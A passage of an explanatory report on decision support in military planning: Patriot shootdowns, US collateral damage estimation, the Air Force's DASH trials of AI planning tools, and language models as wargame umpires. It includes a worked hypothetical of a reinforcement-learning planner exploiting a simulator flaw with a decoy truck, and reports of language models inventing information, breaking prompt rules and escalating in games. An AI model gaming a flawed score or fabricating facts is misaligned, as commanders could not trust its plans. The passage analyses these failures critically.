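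The advantage was smaller for the F/A-18, because the signals that go into a clear written rule can still be lost or disputed. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators of the friendly-fire incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and Hawley's version still differed from Central Command's more than a decade later.

The written rule also didn't help the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew saw a symbol, got no answer to its query and had about a minute to decide, which was too little time to audit the software. Poor human checking of machine advice therefore predates machine learning. Being able to trace a rule helps people correct it later, but overseeing a particular launch also requires time, outside information and a crew that expects the machine to be wrong sometimes.

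Tighter control has a drawback too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Before then, the system had probably saved lives. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. This is a small sample, and the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Still, even Hawley thinks a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling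 every shot.

### Estimating civilian casualties

Officers planning a strike on a building may have days, and the US military gives them a written method for estimating the harm to civilians nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets it out as five levels of analysis, which grow more detailed as the risk becomes harder to rule out:

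1. Initial analysis looks for civilian or otherwise protected objects near the target.
2. General analysis considers precision-guided weapons as a class.
3. Weaponeering analysis looks at particular weapons and ways of using them, such as a different fuse.
4. Refined analysis examines the remaining risk in more detail.
5. Casualty analysis estimates how many civilians the strike will hurt.

An analyst does not need to estimate casualties if an early level of the assessment shows that the weapon's effects will not reach anything protected. If the effects might reach something protected, planners first try to reduce the risk by changing the weapon, the fuse or the aim point. Any protected objects still inside the hazard area then become "collateral concerns".

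The radius of the hazard area comes from reference tables based on the effects data that a joint technical group produces for each weapon. Gregory McNeal writes in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that the process is meant to keep the probability of serious or lethal wounds to non-combatants below 10%. The radius therefore marks an accepted level of risk, and someone just outside it may still get hurt.

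For the number of people, analysts use population-density tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They combine these with a casualty factor that depends on the type of weapon. In simplified form,

expected casualties = people per unit of floor area × floor area affected × casualty factor

Suppose a bomb's effects would reach 1,000 square feet of a house next to the target. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet and the casualty factor is 0.5, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2 casualties. A smaller bomb whose effects did not reach the house would reduce the estimate to zero.

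### Who must approve the strike

Whether a strike is lawful depends on weighing the expected harm against the expected military advantage, so a casualty estimate alone does not settle it. But the estimate can determine who makes the decision. The last of the method's basic questions is whether the rules of engagement require sending the decision to a higher level of command.

McNeal cites public statements by American officials that the president or the secretary of defense had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan if planners expected even one civilian casualty. Under that rule, the strike with the larger bomb would need approval from Washington, while commanders below that level could approve the one with the smaller bomb.

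This gives planners a good reason to look for a less harmful option, but also a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates, since a small difference in a population density table can change who has to approve the strike. An approving officer who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it fell because planners chose a better weapon or because they made a more favorable assumption.

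For operations in Iraq and Syria, a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" set how many expected civilian casualties commanders could accept without seeking higher approval. Defense Daily reports that General Lloyd Austin sometimes gave flexibility to commanders whom the value would have constrained, and that the Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, objected that without such a number nothing forces officers to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Critics could answer that a number can look like an allowance. A policy choice outside the calculation determined what effect a casualty estimate had in practice.

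### What the number leaves out

A collateral damage estimate assumes that planners have identified the target correctly. McNeal reports that when American strikes caused collateral damage, failed identification of the target was responsible in 70% of cases, weapon malfunctions in 22%, and a deliberate decision to accept the harm in only 8%. The casualty formula does not predict the first two causes, and planners can apply it correctly but still estimate the harm to people near the wrong building.

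The 2015 instructions reworded the method's first question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. This is sensible, since the analyst may not have access to the intelligence, but it means that a careful damage estimate is not evidence that anyone identified the target carefully.

The inputs can also be out of date. The satellite or aerial images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend that to 180 if intelligence shows no change in the area. A three-month-old image may still show a house accurately, but it cannot show who moved in yesterday. A density table would also miss that change, because it gives a typical number of occupants for a kind of place.

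A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how far a strike's effects can differ from those expected. An American aircraft dropped a single 500-pound bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers. US Central Command's investigation, released that May, found that 105 civilians had died. Officers had expected limited damage to the building and did not know that families were sheltering inside. Investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there. Better arithmetic would not have changed the estimate much, because it left out the two most important facts, the presence of the families and the explosives.

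Finding out whether the estimates are usually too high or too low requires comparing many of them with what happened, as Blackett's team did with convoy losses; one bad outcome is not enough. A 2018 study described by Defense Daily found that the military had never calibrated the process against real outcomes. The study noted that overestimates might stop strikes needlessly and underestimates might hide harm to civilians. The Pentagon maintains that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

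Training concentrates on applying the method. Analysts qualify in five days, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) that cites a July 2024 edition of the instructions. That may be enough to use the tables correctly, but it does not make up for missing records of how well the tables predict.

### Evidence that the estimates prevented harm

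The best figure in the method's favour comes from McNeal, who reports that less than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the process resulted in collateral damage. The steps probably do some good, because a planner who has to check for a nearby school, and then look for a weapon that will spare it, will sometimes find such a weapon.

The figure is weaker evidence about how much harm the method prevented. McNeal's 2011 paper draws on field interviews and covers most pre-planned operations with air-to-surface weapons and artillery. It doesn't cover strikes that troops call in during a firefight, like the one in Mosul. Pre-planned strikes also leave more time to watch a target and wait for civilians to leave, so some of the low rate may come from patience and better intelligence. The military can also count only the casualties it learns about, and casualties are hard to detect from the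 air. Separating these effects would require recording each estimate and investigating each strike on the ground, including strikes that officers believed had harmed no one.

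## Machine-made tactical plans: the US Air Force's DASH trials

Patriot's software classified one object at a time, and a collateral damage estimate covers a single strike. A course of action is harder to automate because it combines many choices, such as which units go, which route they take and who supports them, and each choice limits the others. Before its 2025 trials, the U.S. Air Force described generating such plans for an air battle as "almost entirely" human work, helped by software that only displayed information.

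In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Programmers had a week or two to build planning tools, and military crews tried them in simulated battles. The Air Force reported that in the third trial, which drew the most attention, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the crews' own. How much that gap means depends on how such software makes plans and how the Air Force ran the comparison.

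### Searching a coded model

The oldest method is to write down the forces, targets and constraints as data and have a program search the combinations. Suppose two aircraft must attack a radar and a bridge, and the staff estimates these chances of success:

| | Radar | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft B | 70% | 20% |

A hurried planner might send aircraft A against the radar, since 90% is the best figure in the table. That leaves aircraft B with the bridge, and the expected number of targets destroyed is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A program that tries both assignments finds that swapping the targets gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If someone then adds the constraint that aircraft B lacks the fuel to reach the radar, the program returns the first plan.

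Ten aircraft can be assigned to ten targets, one aircraft per target, in 3,628,800 ways, not counting routes or timing. Practical programs therefore drop unpromising combinations early or return a good plan that may not be the best. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a system that treated a course of action as a scheduling problem, with a start time for each task. The program changed the start times and simulated the results, while the user decided which tasks it could move and how early or late each could start. Its developers reported that its recommendations were at the level of an expert's.

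Planners can check this kind of advice much as they can check a force ratio, by looking at the numbers and constraints that produced it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that systems built on explicit rules are easy to interpret and consistent with doctrine. But a search covers only what someone has coded. The table above has no entry for cloud, so the program would send aircraft A to the bridge even if cloud blocked its sensor's view of the target.

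### Learning to plan in a simulator

Reinforcement learning finds its plans through a great many practice games in a simulator.

Take a small version of the river crossing. A brigade has four hours to get companies across while enemy guns shell the site. Four terms describe the problem:

- The state is the information the program has when it chooses: the hours left, the companies already across and whether the guns still work.
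- The action is what it does in the next hour, which is either to send one company or to shell the guns.
- The reward is 10 points for each company that gets across.
- The policy is the rule that gives an action for every state.

A company that tries to cross under fire succeeds half the time and otherwise turns back. Shelling takes an hour and always silences the guns, after which every crossing succeeds. Sending a company every hour gets two across on average, for 20 points. Shelling first leaves time for only three crossings, but all of them succeed, for 30 points. With only one hour left, shelling earns nothing and an attempt to cross earns 5 points on average. The best action depends on the state, so the program has to learn a policy rather than a fixed sequence of moves.

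In one common form of reinforcement learning, the program keeps an estimate of how many points each action will lead to in each state. The estimates can all start at zero, and the program updates one after every move:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. The first time a company crosses in the last hour with the guns silent, the estimate for that action rises from 0 to 1. The second time it rises to 1.9, and over many games it approaches 10. Shelling an hour earlier earns no points itself, but its estimate then rises too because it leads to a state where crossing has a high estimate. The program also has to try actions that currently look poor, or it might never discover shelling. A real battle has too many states for a table of estimates, so developers usually train a neural network to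 produce them.

Now suppose the simulator has a flaw. Its programmer made the enemy guns fire at the nearest vehicle, whatever it is, and the program can park an empty truck at the water's edge without using up an hour. Every shell hits the truck, and four companies cross in four hours for 40 points. No plan without the truck can average more than 30, so training favours the truck. Real gunners would soon ignore it. The plan the simulator scored higher would then send a company every hour under fire and get two across on average, one fewer than shelling the guns first.

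The reward in this example was sensible, since the developers wanted companies across the river. The mistake was in the simulated enemy, so rewriting the reward wouldn't fix it. The mistake would also be hard to spot from the plan alone, because decoys sometimes work in war. An officer would have to find out why the guns fired at the truck. Testing the plan in a second simulator would help, unless its programmer had made the same assumption about the guns.

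The best-known military contest for such programs is the DARPA-sponsored AlphaDogfight. As *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* recounts, a program by Heron Systems outperformed those of seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot flew in virtual reality, and the program controlled a simulated F-16. The score is strong evidence that the program could win in that simulator, but it can't show how many of the winning moves depended on simplifications in the simulated flight, which is what a commander would care about.

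It is hard to say how often military developers run into exploits like the truck. Park and colleagues, defence researchers in South Korea, note that security restrictions keep most technical details and evaluations of automated planning systems from the public. But one published answer shows how a flaw could survive testing. DARPA (2025) wanted fast, simplified models to judge the outcomes of courses of action in wargames. When a prospective bidder asked how it would measure their accuracy, DARPA replied that it would compare them with the data or simulations used to build them. This test has the same "base of sand" problem, because a fast copy of the flawed river simulator would pass it while still sending every shell at the truck, as the original did.

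### Prompting a language model

A third method is to give a language model the mission, the available forces, the enemy's position and some doctrine, and ask it for a plan. This requires no custom search program or reward. An early example was COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). According to the summary of its results in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), language models did about as well as reinforcement learning in simulated wargames, and better once a person gave feedback on their plans.

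Price and colleagues explain that language models are appealing because they can draw on general knowledge and start at once, without training on each problem, but point out that they are not trained to produce winning plans. The COA-GPT comparison took place in a simulated wargame, so it has the same weakness as any other result scored that way.

Their own trial looked at what happens when a person has to use the advice. Price and most of the team work for CAE, a simulation company, and one author works for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. They built an assistant for someone protecting a secure site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. One language model wrote an overall plan in about two minutes from the mission, the rules and US Army training manuals. A second turned that plan into a suggested next step within about ten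 seconds whenever the situation changed, and a third answered the user's questions.

Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, each played four sessions, two with the assistant and two without. In each session they faced either five threats one after another or fourteen that could overlap. The researchers varied the order of the sessions so that practice would not favour one condition. The assistant's suggestions were credible, but participants did not resolve threats measurably better or respond faster when they had it. They used it fairly little and found it distracting, especially when they were busy. The researchers also saw it invent information and break rules in its prompt.

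Ten civilians are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the trial used OpenAI models from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed. A better model may fabricate less, but it might still be as distracting, because someone in the middle of a crisis has to stop and read its output.

Developers can also combine the methods, for example by having a language model read the commander's order and a search program assign the aircraft. The Air Force has not said which methods the DASH tools used. This makes its results harder to interpret, because a missing constraint, a simulator exploit and an invented fact require different checks.

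### Fast plans and subtle mistakes

Most of the people testing the DASH tools were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force maps the decisions that command requires in its Transformational Model, which has more than 50 decision points according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Each trial in 2025 focused on one function from that model. Holding the trials at an unclassified site in Las Vegas made it easier for companies and allies to take part.

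Most of the official figures come from articles by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers DASH 1, in which five teams built tools that recommend which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to resupplying it. Crews fought one simulated battle without the tools and then a similar one with them. The average decision time fell to a seventh with the tools, which also generated three times as many valid options. Their errors were similar to human error.

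The crews used the tools only in the second battle, so some of the improvement may be due to practice or to a difference in difficulty between the two scenarios. Price and colleagues avoided the practice problem by varying the order. Still, a few days of practice seems unlikely to explain a seven-fold drop.

DASH 2 tested tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again similar to human performance.

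Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters in September 2025 that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He blamed them on the two-week development time and expected later versions to make fewer errors.

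Henley and Claude may both be right, since the software could make mistakes about as often as people do and still produce far more bad plans in total. If 70% of a tool's recommendations are valid, 1,800 out of 6,000 are invalid. Henley also uses the 70% figure to describe one tool, and says a single change to its algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. The higher figure is an estimate for a corrected tool, and even at 90%, 600 of the 6,000 recommendations would be invalid.

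The speed figures also vary. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's numbers that the software was 400 times faster per plan; the same numbers make it 120 times faster at delivering a first set of plans. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. None of these ratios appears to include the time a person needs to check the output. If an officer spent two minutes checking each of the ten plans, that would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing their three.

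Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations according to the situation and the commander's intent, so a busy crew could look only at the top few. This saves time if the ranking is good. But if a tool doesn't account for the weather, its top five plans may all have the same fault. An officer can't find that fault by comparing the plans with one another, and needs to know about the weather from another source.

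### The 97% result

DASH 3, in September 2025, went further than the earlier trials. According to a government notice reposted by BidNet Direct, the task was to take a weapon already matched to a target, work out what other support it needed, and plan a sequence of events that would get all the forces involved to the fight and leave them in a sensible position afterwards. A bomber, for example, might need refuelling, jamming and attacks on air defences along one of several possible routes.

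Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Ohlund's results. The tools generated courses of action in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best of them achieved 97% "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid.

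Those speed figures are slightly inconsistent. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, while getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95% or more. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the figures came from different comparisons, and the article does not explain how they were measured.

The article doesn't give the number of plans either. If both percentages are plain shares rounded to the nearest whole number, the best tool must have submitted at least 29 plans and the people at least 21, but the real numbers could be much larger. The article also doesn't say who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from software, or what made a plan viable. The BidNet Direct notice lists core questions for the trial, including how many decision opportunities the participants recognised or missed, but that count is not a rule for scoring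 plans.

The headline comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, so some of the winner's lead could be luck. If all seven tools had a 90% chance of getting any plan right and each submitted 30 plans, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one scored 97% or higher. Luck could therefore raise a 90% tool's score to 97%, but it could not bring a 48% tool close to that. The best tool probably did beat the crews under the conditions of the trial. The published figures don't show whether the average tool did, or by how much.

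The conditions also favoured software. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the Air Force had deliberately taken crews "outside of their comfort zone". Some problems were familiar, such as planning an airstrike, but others involved an odd electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy vessel adrift. The participants had mostly trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour, and the organisers put them under stress on purpose.

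The trial also used unclassified approximations of real weapons and networks, so the crews could not rely on performance figures they already knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This is a real advantage, because a war against a capable enemy could well present crews with unfamiliar problems and too much to read. The 48% figure is relevant to those conditions, but it does not measure how well battle managers plan the missions they have trained for.

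A good deal of human work also went into the winning score. Ohlund said that the company with the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The reported time of one minute doesn't appear to include that preparation. In a real operation the data would keep changing, so someone would have to keep preparing it or build software that did so reliably.

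Weather is another weak point. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so people inserted events such as a closed airfield by hand. In SIGNAL Media's article, the squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, calls weather a key focus of the trial, but Henley quotes Ohlund as saying it wasn't a primary focus. Claude's example of what the tools got wrong in DASH 2 was matching sensors to the weather, and a trial in which people inserted weather events by hand is poor evidence that the tools could now do this correctly.

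The organisers also reported seeing no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. Breaking Defense notes that basing a model's answers on a defined, checked set of data is a recognised way to reduce them, and the briefing package provided such a set. That helps only with facts that are in the package and correct. If the judges used the same spreadsheets to decide whether a missile could destroy a target, any error in them would have affected both the plan and its score.

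Even a fully accurate validity score would not measure how good a plan is. A bomber may have enough fuel for two routes, one far more dangerous than the other, and both plans could count as valid. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That describes a draft for a person to finish, which is closer to how the Air Force says it wants to use the tools. The trial's headline numbers compare software with people, but it would be more useful to measure how well people plan with the software's help. DASH 1 tried to measure that, and so did Price and colleagues, with very different results.

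Ohlund himself told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was fit for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The trial chained together the functions from the previous year. One tool recommended actions against a target, the next ranked the weapons that could carry them out, and the last added the supporting forces. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

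Small error rates matter more when tools are chained. If three tools each get their part right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right about 91% of the time, or 73% if each is right 90% of the time. With thirteen steps at 97%, the whole plan would be free of errors only about 67% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since a later step or a person may catch an earlier mistake. But some mistakes are hard to recover from. If the first tool never suggests jamming a radar, the others will rank weapons and plan support only for the options it did suggest, and nothing in the final list will show that jamming was left out.

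The published results of MASH concern speed. Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and could complete five or six with the software. This is one participant's estimate, made after a week of practicing and watching programmers adjust the tool to the crews' feedback. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the previous successes. Neither article gives an error rate.

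Another DASH trial followed in July. Govly's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026) reproduces the call to companies, which offered each up to $36,000 for two weeks' work on tools for positioning and supplying forces. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) instead mentions recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, so the trial may have covered more than the call described. At these prices the Air Force was buying prototypes, so it would be a mistake to judge them as finished products or to use their scores to predict how a finished system will perform on classified networks with messier data.

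Henley reports some improvements in method in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement, and software recorded how the crews worked in baseline runs and with the companies' tools. Crews and programmers could see those measurements after each run. The article gives no figures for speed or validity, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the 97% held up.

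The Air Force is considering how much of the planning people should do. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a "human in the loop" helps create the decision, while a "human on the loop" makes some final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. Finney said that a human would always have the last word. Both arrangements count as decision support, but a person on the loop has less chance to see which options the computer left out.

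Ohlund wants future trials to present complex, ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to war but much harder to mark, because judges who can agree fairly easily that an aircraft lacks the fuel for its route may not agree on whether a commander should risk two tankers to save a drifting ship. A percentage of "valid" plans would be little help to the commander in making that choice.

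## Language models as players and umpires in staff wargames

Staffs use wargames to find out what happens to a plan once an enemy reacts to it, which the Air Force's score for valid plans does not measure. Several armed forces have now given part of the umpire's job to language models.

### Tables or judgement

In the 1820s Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard presented a game called Kriegsspiel to the chief of the General Staff. Its umpires settled each exchange of fire with tables and dice, a method called rigid adjudication. The tables were too slow for realistic operations, and by the 1870s many umpires had turned to free adjudication, in which an experienced officer hears both sides' moves and decides the result by judgement. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) also describes semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules give a result that the lead umpire may change.

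The quality of free adjudication depends on the umpire. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes an old complaint about it: "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!" Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, argues that the umpire is the dominant player because everyone else must accept the umpire's version of events.

A language model resembles a free umpire in that it accepts a plan in ordinary prose and can rule on a move that no table covers, but nobody can trace its ruling to a line in a table. It also lacks an officer's experience of command, and relies on its training text and any documents the staff supplies. If those documents include tables, the model may follow them, which brings the game closer to rigid adjudication.

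### Trials at two American colleges

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a trial on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific and then wargamed it with a language model as umpire. Faculty had loaded the model with the scenario, doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile effectiveness. Officers entered each unit's location, task and purpose in a spreadsheet, and the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and new intelligence. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each ruling before continuing.

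The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. In the sixth turn, the model's output pointed to a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. Planners can check such a warning independently by adding up fuel consumption.

The officers also had to correct the umpire repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and some of its loss estimates were too optimistic. When the game's text exceeded what the model could handle, they had to brief it again.

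According to the article, hundreds of random repetitions inside each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand. This is hard to accept because repeating a turn varies the luck but not the players' decisions. The article also doesn't specify what carried out the repetitions, and a language model can write "25% average losses" without calculating an average. Staff and students who took part wrote the article, and they want the method to become the default in the college's planning exercises. The article reports no independent check of the rulings.

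Thad Weist's trial at the same college, in which long prompts favoured the friendly side, also produced a useful argument over a single ruling. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this was too generous and asked for the reasoning. The answer cited full support from aircraft and artillery, which the officers had assumed would make little difference. They then reran the turn with weaker support:

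| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Small Wars Journal treats this as proof that the model's logic was sound. The results do fall in a sensible order, and the argument exposed an unstated assumption, which is a good reason to hold a wargame. But the officers never compared the 75% with a real battle or another combat model. Only one result is reported for each setting, so we also can't tell whether the gap between 65% and 70% would recur in a second run.

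The Army War College left more of the judgement to people. Its three-day game, Pacific Strategy, covers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Student teams briefed their plans and submitted 5 to 10 pages each turn. Instructors discussed the likely results, then used a language model to compare the plans, recommend an outcome and write a timeline and intelligence report. If the moves led to major combat, the instructors decided who won and the model filled in the losses. In one report, two Chinese brigades landing in the south lost about 70% of their strength. The model occasionally made up details, which the instructors had to edit out.

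The instructors gave the model no criteria for recommending an outcome in the first run. It compared the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they used allies. War Room notes that these criteria generally mirror the college's curriculum. This match is limited evidence of good judgment, because the instructors had loaded the course material into the model, and a plan might have done well for echoing the course.

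Factual questions also kept coming up, such as how far an aircraft carrier can sail in 72 hours. The instructors want agreed figures for these, partly to stop competitive students from "calling foul". Such figures would restore some of the tables that free adjudication had removed.

### NATO's Frontlines of Rasputitsa

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested language models at applying the rules, helping players, running one of the sides and writing scenarios. Its *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases of testing. In the first, AI played an entire game without people. The story held together, but there were "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played alongside the models, which taught the rules well but were less accurate at applying them. For the third, the designers put the rules into a structured format, and compliance with the rules and the clarity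 of rulings improved significantly.

The centre gives no figures, so the size of that improvement is unknown. The first two phases still suggest that a machine umpire's prose is a poor guide to whether its rulings are correct. A model can explain a rule correctly, break it in the next ruling and still produce a convincing account of the battle, so players will notice the error only if someone keeps track of the board.

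Writing scenarios is easier to supervise because designers can check the material before anyone plays. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling of the German armed forces' planning office, describes a prototype wargame that began at a NATO hackathon in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new game cards, and the developers reviewed each one and adjusted its effects. They chose that model, which is now badly out of date, over the more advanced GPT-4 partly because it placed fewer restrictions on military questions.

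Magnuson (2026) reports in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* that NATO had for the first time used AI, on a small scale, to help organise a major exercise, and that its leaders had asked for more.

### GenWar: a language model in front of a simulator

A language model doesn't have to decide the result itself. The GenWar Lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an American research centre that does defence work, has built a tool called GenWar Sim that hands the fighting to a conventional simulator. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) describes how it works, and Army Times adds details from the people running it:

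1. A player describes a move in plain English, such as attacking in one place and defending in another.
2. The software translates this into orders and stores them in a database.
3. Ordinary program code reads the orders and runs them in AFSIM, a government-owned simulator with physics-based models of weapons and sensors.
4. The language model reports the result in plain English.

If a ship sinks, an analyst can in principle find the order that sent it there, check the simulator's settings and rerun the engagement. Players can also go back a turn and try another move.

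Only part of the game is traceable in this way. If a player says "hold fire unless attacked" and the stored order is just "hold fire", the simulator will correctly calculate the consequences of the wrong order, so the player needs to read the stored order before the run starts. GenWar also has AI agents that play advisers and enemy leaders, and no physical law determines what an enemy leader will do. Davis and Blumenthal's "base of sand" complaint still applies to the simulator's combat assumptions.

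AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that GenWar Sim returns results in about a minute. Conventional simulation studies take three to twelve months but go into much more detail. Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, told Defense News that AI can offer "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster.

### One disputed move

In Epstein's example, the same move succeeds under a rule table and fails under a language model. A player proposes an action, claims it has a 60% chance of success and lists arguments for and against it. The umpire sets a target number, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die roll, plus any bonus, reaches it. In this case, the roll is 10.

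Under the written rules, the target comes from the player's own claim:

target = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1

A player's claim of 60% sets the target at 9. The rules add a bonus of 2, which brings the total to 12, so the action succeeds. The losing opponent can check the arithmetic and dispute the 60%. The opponent can also object to the bonus rule, because it gives a player a bigger bonus for listing more favourable arguments. Pointing to fog or tired troops would not help unless the rules account for them.

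An experienced officer acting as umpire might put the chance at 50% because the troops are tired. The target would then be 11, and the same roll would fail. The player can object that the troops rested overnight, ask what experience the estimate is based on, or complain that the umpire was more lenient with the other side an hour ago. The officer can answer and change the ruling. But if the officer is stubborn or biased, the player cannot appeal to a table.

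Epstein gave the real move and the same roll to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and let it judge freely. The model set the target at 12 with no bonus, a 45% chance of success, and the action failed. The model's explanation may be unreliable, so it is more useful for the player to check which facts it received, then change one and see whether the ruling changes, as Weist's group did. The player can also have the identical move judged again, which is hard to do with an officer who remembers the first answer. The players should agree beforehand how many times to repeat a ruling, so that the loser can't keep asking until the answer changes.

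### More games, and the wrong enemy

APL hopes to run hundreds of wargames within days, which could show whether a plan succeeds often or only once. Machine players could also ease a staffing shortage. Weller and colleagues say that specialists on Russia and China are hard to get, as are the facilitators who keep a game running.

It is less certain that the technology reduces the number of staff needed overall. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants. The game used simulation to help adjudicate part of the fighting at sea and AI tools to help analyse the game. Both needed extra staff, expertise, computers and space. The analysts kept the AI's findings separate from their own and then compared the two, which is a sensible precaution but also takes work.

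The more serious risk is that officers learn to beat the model. An officer who plays it 50 times may discover that it always reacts to a feint in the north, and come to expect the same of a real enemy. More games with the same model and instructions make this worse, because the officer gets more practice against the same predictable responses.

The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University tested an off-the-shelf AI system as the Russian side in a game about an Arctic crisis, against NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside Russia specialists judged how plausible its play was (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). The AI put coherent pressure on the allies through economic coercion and deniable operations. But NSI found it weak at representing the psychology of leaders, friction between institutions and the volatile decisions NSI associates with Russia in a crisis. Players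 could come to expect a more orderly opponent than the real one. Because no Russian officials took part, even the favourable findings show only that the AI matched what these experts expect of Russia.

Mather, one of GenWar's leaders, told AFCEA that how well a model can replicate an adversary is a "much harder question" than whether it can play one the way an American officer would. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that copied human decisions would capture how weird people are.

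The game's instructions also affect how AI players behave. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a few trial games in which AI players became far more willing to escalate once one side had an explicit goal. Human players may therefore mistake the effect of the designer's instructions for the enemy's character. Changing the model and its instructions between games would help them notice this, as would regular games against people.

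### Checking a machine umpire

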